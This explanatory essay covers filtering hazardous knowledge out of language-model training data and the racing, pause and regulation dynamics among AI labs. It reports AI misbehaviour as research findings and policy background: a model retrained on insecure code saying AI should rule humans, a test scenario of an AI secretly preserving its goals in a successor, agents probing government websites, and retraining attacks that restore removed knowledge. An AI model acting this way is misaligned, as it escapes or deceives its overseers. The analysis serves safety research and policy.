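A developer first defines the hazard. "Biology that could help someone make a weapon" is too vague for a program to apply, so researchers work from examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 24,453 biology documents that researchers use as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A language model extracted a list of key terms from these documents.

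The next step is to train the classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues did with about 198,000 labelled documents. Experts labelled the biology documents as hazardous or ordinary, and a language model labelled the general text.

The developer then screens the training set. Running even a small classifier over every document is slow, so O'Brien and colleagues first searched for the key terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them. That cleared more than 90% of the documents, leaving only the rest for the classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, checked a sample of flagged documents by hand at Anthropic and found that it matched the weapons-related material they meant to remove.

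The developer then trains a model from scratch on what is left, usually adding harmless text to replace what the filter removed, and tests it on the hazardous subject and the ordinary subjects closest to it. The usual test is WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. It must be used with care, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

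### Mistakes at the scale of a training set

Suppose a training set contains a billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It leaves 5,000 hazardous documents in the training set and removes about ten million harmless ones, more than a hundred for every hazardous document it catches. Even a 1% error rate removes this many because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by almost ten thousand to one.

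A second stage of review helps because it has to read only the ten million or so flagged documents. The developer can therefore afford a slower and more accurate classifier. Suppose this one confirms 98% of the hazardous documents it sees and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones:

| Filter | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, catching 95% and wrongly flagging 1% | 5,000 | 10 million |
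| The same stage followed by a second review | 6,900 | 200,000 |
| A stricter first stage, catching 99% and wrongly flagging 5%, followed by the same review | 2,980 | 1 million |

The second review cannot catch hazardous documents that the first stage missed, and it lets a few more through. Its main benefit is that the developer can make the first stage much stricter without losing tens of millions of harmless documents. With the stricter first stage, the two stages together let through fewer hazardous documents and discard fewer harmless ones than the single filter does. These figures assume that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and the gain would be smaller if both misclassified the same documents.

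In practice, the classifier reduced the share of documents removed by a smaller amount. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered data for the last part of pretraining, using key terms alone removed 9.4% of documents, and sending the matches on to the classifier lowered that to 5.0%.

A second filtering stage can also make the results worse. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, recognised such text best but cost too much to run on everything, so they tried using it to review what a small classifier had flagged. The model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on hazard questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which Claude had written, did not resemble real web pages closely enough.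 Developers who report a classifier's accuracy should therefore say what kind of documents they tested it on.

Removing harmless documents by mistake may also do more damage as models grow. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power, models do best when low-quality web text is left in, because large models extract useful information even from very noisy data. Mohri studied filtering for quality, not hazard, but the finding suggests that a frontier developer could make some use of nearly every harmless document a filter removes.

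Filtering tokens instead of whole documents can preserve more useful knowledge. An article about water-saving greenhouses may contain one sentence about food-borne disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford built a classifier that scores each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" means different things in medicine and computing. In the stronger version of their method, they replaced each flagged token with a blank placeholder and never trained the model to predict it. When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, the model kept more of its knowledge of biology with token filtering than with document filtering.

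A classifier still sorts text by topic, which may differ from what a model learns from it. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each token contributed to a given ability. Its developers retrained one of O'Brien's filtered models on 130 million tokens, mostly hazard-related biology, then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that had helped most on biosecurity questions. The model's error on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. Tracing influence through the trillions of tokens in a frontier training set would be a much bigger job.

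### Keeping a field out of a model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On hazard questions without answer options, they did no better than chance. The best safeguards added after training did about as well, and filtering showed an advantage only when the researchers tried to undo its effects.

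At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Filtering lowered their model's score on hazard questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They correctly describe this as a one-third reduction in the margin above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, but the unfiltered model's score was already close to chance. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

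Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after removing medical text from the training data, as a stand-in for dangerous content. They measured how much less computing power a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest model, it would need about 30 times less when they had filtered out whole documents and 7,000 times less when they had filtered out individual tokens.

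If those ratios held for a frontier model like Tern, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, document filtering would leave it with the medical knowledge of a model trained with 2 × 10^24. That is several times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, so Tern would still know plenty of medicine. Token filtering would reduce its medical knowledge to that of a model trained with about 9 × 10^21 operations, far fewer than GPT-3 used.

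Filtering also works on specialised biological models, though less evenly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral sequences. The models can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. As the models grew, those trained without viral sequences gained only 36% as much skill on viral proteins as those trained with them, but 99% as much on other proteins.

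Most of the drop in performance on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses. For some other families, the filtered model was almost as good as the unfiltered one, so an average over all viruses makes the protection look broader than it was. A regulator would need results for each pathogen of concern.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the kind of material they had filtered out, an attack that any user of an open-weight model could attempt. The models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not weaken the effect of filtering, though it quickly undid one of the best safeguards added after training.

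Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one retraining run of this kind costs about $50. In their own experiments on protein models, restoring the lost performance at the largest size cost between $47 and $79. By the usual rule of thumb, this retraining took less than half a per cent of the computing power used to train the model originally.

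The data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP and its associated documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and those documents are fairly harmless. Assembling dangerous material would probably take more expertise. This supports combining a filter with controls on hazardous data at its source, since the filter protects an open-weight model only while the missing material is hard to find. Filtering out data on viral proteins may not protect a model for long, because most of their sequences are already public.

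In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered knowledge harder to restore through retraining. They removed medical documents from the training set but kept some as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model slightly worse at predicting the removed documents. At one billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. A model trained with the extra steps needed 2.1 million, about 20 times as many. Its general ability hardly changed, although its biology performance fell slightly more than with filtering alone.

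The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are 3,000 times the 100,000 here. The models differ in size, but the difference in tests probably explains more of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, which a model may achieve largely by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts. A claim that a filter "resists retraining" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

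A rule that banned hazardous documents from training would also ban the method in *DETER* that made ignorance most durable, because the developer has to train on those documents to suppress what they teach. A better rule would specify what the finished model must be unable to do and how much retraining that inability must withstand. Such a rule would require capability tests, which have their own difficulties.

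### Changing what a model reads about AI

Training content can also shape how a model behaves. Training data includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers about deceptive ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such writing makes models behave worse. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then gave each version thousands of invented situations with one good option and one bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor can either build in the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own.

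| Training content | Bad choices in situations the added documents covered (%) | Bad choices in other situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training content, yet adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer could try different versions without restarting pretraining. After post-training, average scores on seven ability tests fell modestly, from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

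The ordinary model made the bad choice 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance. This looks more like indifference than a settled preference for bad conduct, so the experiment mainly shows that good examples can teach a preference. The result for situations that the added documents had not covered rules out simple memorisation. But a language model had written all the questions in the same two-option format, and a model that picks the right option in such a question may still act badly during a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to test on long tasks.

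The effect lasted through a fairly simple form of post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which was unexpected given its earlier scores. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on stories about bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to train away.

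Some evidence suggests that what a model learns early in training lasts. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that further training quickly erased behaviour learned late, while behaviour learned in pretraining was much more robust. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work in which some effects also survived reinforcement learning.

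The stress tests were less encouraging. Late in the training of GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger Chinese open-weight model, researchers added 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of principles. They then trained it on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same action, so the examples alone could not show which motive to adopt. They found that the documents generally could not make up for even small errors in post-training. The documents also worked less well when the model never saw an example of the behaviour they described.

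This fits Pachocki's worry that hard training can erode good dispositions. Good examples in pretraining may give developers a better starting point but do not replace careful work later, and Tice and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

### Content with unexpected effects

Several experiments have shown that it can be difficult to tell from reading a document what it will teach a model. Content rules depend on someone being able to make that judgment.

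In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should rule over humans. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a computer security class.

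Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It makes a content rule harder to write, because insecure code is common on the web and looks harmless compared with instructions for making a weapon. The effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code. Tice and colleagues note that later work found the same effect in realistic post-training. They also found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent it. The best defences they list are applied later, for example by telling the model during training that the bad behaviour was requested.

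Training content can also carry a trait that no reader could see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. A misaligned model passed on some of its bad behaviour in the same way. The effect, which they called subliminal learning, generally did not occur when the two models had different base models.

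That limit makes the finding less alarming for text from the open web. The effect is more of a problem inside a company, where developers often train a new model on text from a related older one. No classifier that reads the text could catch the effect. The developer would have to know which model wrote each sample and whether that model was sound, so records of where data came from may be more useful here than a filter.

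Models can also work out facts that their training content never states. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. The model could then say that this city was Paris and answer questions about it. Small models often failed at harder versions of the task. Removing the documents that state a dangerous fact may therefore not stop a model from inferring it from clues scattered across other documents.

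O'Brien and colleagues tried adding deliberately false documents about hazardous biology to the training data, expecting that a model taught false information would be harder to retrain than one taught nothing on the subject. Surprisingly, the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazard questions. The researchers suspect that biology-related text, even when wrong, helped the models guess better on the test.

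Finally, some harmful content in the training data can make a model easier to correct. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2025 that adding toxic posts to a small model's pretraining data made the model more toxic before any suppression was applied. But the model also learned to represent toxicity more distinctly, so standard methods for suppressing it worked better, and the final model could be less toxic than one trained on clean text. *Safety Pretraining* describes a related approach that combines filtering with rewriting unsafe web text in a safer context and teaching refusal during pretraining. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models made this way, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones.

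O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile these results with the case for filtering, which they seem to contradict. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents is unlikely to learn it. Rudeness or a willingness to help criminals requires no special knowledge and can emerge from almost any training data, so a model may need to be trained on examples of such behaviour to avoid it.

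A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might also fail to recognise a dangerous question, and so not refuse it. Rathi and Radford found that this depends on the filtering method. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered models refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

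### What filtering cannot reach

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazard-related biology and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made them fail even when given the passage. No combination of defences tested withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

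The researchers add that someone who can find a dangerous passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring for a short factual answer than for a frontier model that could find ten difficult papers, explain them to a novice and spot the mistake in a procedure. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could also make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library for approved virologists only, which would be cheaper than training a second model.

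A pretraining filter also cannot block skills that a model learns through reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. Its abilities kept improving with more of this training and showed no sign of levelling off. None of the filtering experiments described here followed pretraining with comparable reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown whether a model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous field after pretraining would still lack it after such training, particularly if the tasks let it search for information.

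In these experiments, researchers removed hazardous biology, weapons knowledge, medicine or viral proteins, all of which contain many specific facts. No one removed the ability to attack computers while keeping the ability to program. In the example of a billion documents, the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. With code, the same page may teach both attack and repair, so no threshold may give a tolerable error rate. General reasoning is even harder to filter out because it isn't confined to a particular set of documents. A model that reasons well enough might reconstruct some of what the filter removed, much as scientists discovered it the first time.

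### From small models to the frontier

In controlled filtering experiments with publicly known model sizes, the largest language models had 6.9 billion parameters. Tern has 500 billion, and developers have trained models in that range for years. The largest uncertainty about filtering is probably whether the results carry over to models of that size.

Some trends are favourable. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with every increase in model size, and Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern for proteins. The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method over plain filtering grew from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier could make an effective filter if they lowered its threshold and trained with enough computing power.

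Other evidence is less favourable. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger language models needed proportionally less retraining to recover. Larger protein models needed proportionally more, so the trend may depend on the kind of model. Treutlein's results suggest that larger models are better at inferring what their training data doesn't state explicitly. Mohri found that larger models learn more from noisy text, so they may also learn more from the hazardous documents that filters miss.

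There is little direct evidence from large models, and it is discouraging. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They think the results may depend on the details of the filter. This one failure is a reason not to assume that a success at 6.9 billion parameters will hold at 500 billion, though it does not show that filtering cannot work on models the size of gpt-oss. A large developer could settle much of this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same size, between 6.9 billion and 500 billion parameters, and publishing both results.

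### What developers report

Many developers already filter their training data to some extent. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited public statements from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work.

Developers of biological models tend to be more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues call data filtering the field's preferred safeguard. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Researchers have since retrained Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes, which improved some of its abilities that could be misused.

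Developers of general-purpose models disclose much less. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked that it worked. Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint about the reports companies publish with their models. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether filtering failed on gpt-oss because the model was large or because the filter was weak.

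## How competition between companies affects each approach

A company can want its whole industry to slow down and still have good reasons to keep going itself. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though getting them to agree could be difficult.

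### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or push ahead. Each number is the value of an outcome to a laboratory, counting both profit and safety.

| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A pushes ahead | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to push ahead or hold back. If B holds back, A's payoff is 4 for pushing ahead and 3 for holding back. If B pushes ahead, A's payoff is 2 for pushing ahead and 1 for holding back. A therefore does better by pushing ahead whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back would not help, because each company would gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than one unit for pushing ahead would make holding back the better choice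 whatever the other company did.

The payoffs change if a laboratory that pushes alone shares the danger it creates. It still wins customers, but its owners and staff would suffer along with everyone else if its model escaped control. Suppose this lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Each laboratory now does better by holding if the other holds (3 against 2.5), but still does better by pushing if the other pushes (2 against 1). Assurance then matters more than punishment, because each laboratory will hold if it has good reason to think the other will. With these payoffs, A should hold if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to hold.

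The more rivals a company has, the harder it is for the company to be confident that they will all hold back. If it has four rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 66%, which is too low for that confidence.

Which payoffs apply depends partly on what company leaders believe. Leaders who think loss of control is likely will see the second set, and those who think the fears are overblown will see the first. If even one company's leaders think the fears are overblown, it will push ahead regardless, and its rivals will then do better by pushing ahead too.

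Real companies also face this choice repeatedly. With the first payoffs, a company that pushes ahead gains one unit now but loses one in every later round if its rival stops holding back, so fear of retaliation can lead both to hold back. That fear is unlikely to deter a company if pushing ahead once could give it a permanent lead, as some people expect from recursive self-improvement.

### Racing to the precipice

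*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem more fully. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

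Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ is the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skimping on safety.

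The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε/*n* to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

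se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams, more enmity and a smaller μ all make the race more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues then let teams know their own capability, or everybody's. If all capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety just far enough that the runner-up has no reason to compete, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of the lead. A leader 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster:

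| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known (%) | Each team knows its own (%) | All capabilities public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds generally. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

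### Whether laboratories should publish their training losses

The result is a less direct warning to OpenAI and Anthropic than it seems, although both have published figures for their pretraining loss. Both companies already have a good idea of their own capabilities, so publishing moves them from the second-last column of the table towards the last. That raises the risk from 33% to 42% in one row and lowers it from 56% to 42% in another. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

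The published figures also reveal less than capabilities do in the model, because they show how fast a rival is improving but not who is ahead. News that a rival has sped up might still make a company hurry.

More importantly, the teams in this model each make one choice and cannot make agreements. Information can make them race harder, but it cannot help them check that a rival is keeping its word, which laboratories A and B need to do when they share the danger. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy can hinder trust. Publishing losses without an agreement could well intensify a close race, but an agreement to limit losses could not work without some kind of reporting. Companies could avoid much of the provocation by reporting to an auditor who tells rivals only whether everyone has complied.

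*IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Nobody has to enforce the pact, because the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards for being first are high, though, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The paper is about competition between great powers, but two companies could face the same problem.

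### Holding back alone

Supporters of limits propose three responses to this pressure: restraint by one company, shared commitments among rivals, and law. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best-documented test of the first.

OpenAI first halted training in July after the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI said it was also responding to preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy.

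On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. Three days later it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

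Altman and Brockman wrote in November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported, but they gave no figure. They argued that companies need shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time to catch up, and suspected that publicity played a part. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan so that it could keep serving existing ones, so it had a use for any chips freed from training.

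There is better evidence that OpenAI remained commercially ambitious during the pause. On 29 September, with training halted, it announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". By November the company had a stronger unreleased model, so the halt was probably short. It shows that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, but not that it could sustain a year-long halt.

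Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is also unilateral. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies already took rivals' behaviour into account. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the "Critical" threshold, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

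Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in February 2025, states that whether the company adopts some precautions may depend on whether other developers do too. The company reasons that these precautions do society little good unless all the relevant developers take them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar exception. Under the versions in force in 2025, the company reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to delaying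 development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

These clauses make sense if the second set of payoffs is right, since a laboratory gets its worst outcome when it holds back while a rival pushes ahead. OpenAI's version also limits how far standards can fall. If a rival's safeguards drop from 10 to 4 on some scale, OpenAI's might drop to 5 but not to 4. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has lapsed, and is under pressure to conclude that the rival has.

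*Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to Anthropic's condition that it must stop only if it is in the lead. In the paper's model, the further ahead a leader is, the more safety precautions it can take without losing the race. The condition works badly in a close race, because if Anthropic and OpenAI both had such a policy and each thought the other might be slightly ahead, neither would have to stop.

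### The White House Accord

Six companies made a shared commitment on 29 September 2026, when President Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should have:

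- internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs

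The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding, and it leaves open the possibility that Congress will later make its measures law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports, while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several signatories had already adopted some of these practices, and points out that such controls sometimes fail, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in.

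The accord's four layers don't limit how capable a model may become or how fast, so a company can comply fully and keep developing more capable models. Outside auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so their findings don't assure rivals that the company is being careful. Rivals would learn more if the regular meetings produced a common standard and auditors published whether each company met it.

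A week earlier, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had similarly called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents, to make collective action easier. Companies have been slower to agree on pacing itself. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry, and expected OpenAI to struggle to get every frontier developer to accept one.

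### What antitrust law allows

Rivals who agree to slow down may also break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to train no model above a certain size might closely resemble an agreement to limit output.

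Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to limit AI capability because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

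In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls through an arrangement they had presented as cooperation on a public problem. The companies settled. An agreement to pace AI could likewise give companies cover to stop competing on safety research or price, which is why such agreements raise antitrust concerns.

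Antitrust law allows each company to slow down on its own, and it allows rivals to lobby Congress together for a law that binds them all. Courts generally weigh the benefits and harms of joint safety standards instead of condemning them outright, so agreeing on a test for hacking ability is much safer legally than agreeing on a date to stop training. The pact that Stafford and Trager describe would be risky for companies, because one competitor would be compensating another for staying out of a line of research.

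Federal officials can also sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. Congress could write a narrower exemption for AI safety, but signing a document at the White House does not by itself provide one. Antitrust law is therefore a much smaller obstacle to pacing agreements that the government supervises than to private ones.

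### Three proposals in Congress

A law could change the incentives for every developer at once. OpenAI called for a federal framework in June 2026, arguing that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found a weakness in the framework's central requirement, a government evaluation before each release. The evaluator could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement could therefore delay a company that was rushing to release a model, but could not stop it.

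By December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer would have to do before anyone found its model dangerous:

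| Proposal | Distinctive duties | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | None beyond the power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Releases wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Companies admit government evaluators and are liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

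The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required model cards (public descriptions of each model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such rules would give companies better information about one another. But without a binding standard, a company could honestly report weak precautions and continue development until the government intervened.

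Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act does, would reduce the reward for rushing a product to market. It would have less effect on the models that companies use internally to build their successors, which matter most for recursive self-improvement. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to changing companies' incentives directly. Evaluators inside each company would provide assurance, liability would make a careless developer pay for harm like the Hugging Face break-in, and a speed limit would apply to everyone.

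But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Passage is also far from certain. The draft has one Republican backer, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### Pacing the domestic industry

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed account of how a government might slow all its AI companies together. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest measure and moving to better but harder ones. Each measure deals with competition differently.

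A temporary pause would come first, since an auditor could quite easily check that all of a company's computing power was serving customers. The next step would introduce the minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check only that the company had published nearly all the code and results from its safety share, not whether each project was really about safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would therefore also give its rivals the improvements.

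Letting every company use the same fixed percentage of its chips freely would keep the ranking of companies roughly as it is. At 5%, a company with a million chips could use 50,000 freely, while a rival with 200,000 could use 10,000. This should reassure the leader, but smaller companies would probably object, and any company could increase the number it uses freely by buying more chips. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

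The alternative to fixed shares is to make companies wait perhaps nine months before using a new model for AI research. The newest model would then give a company no immediate advantage in building the next one. The delay would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself.

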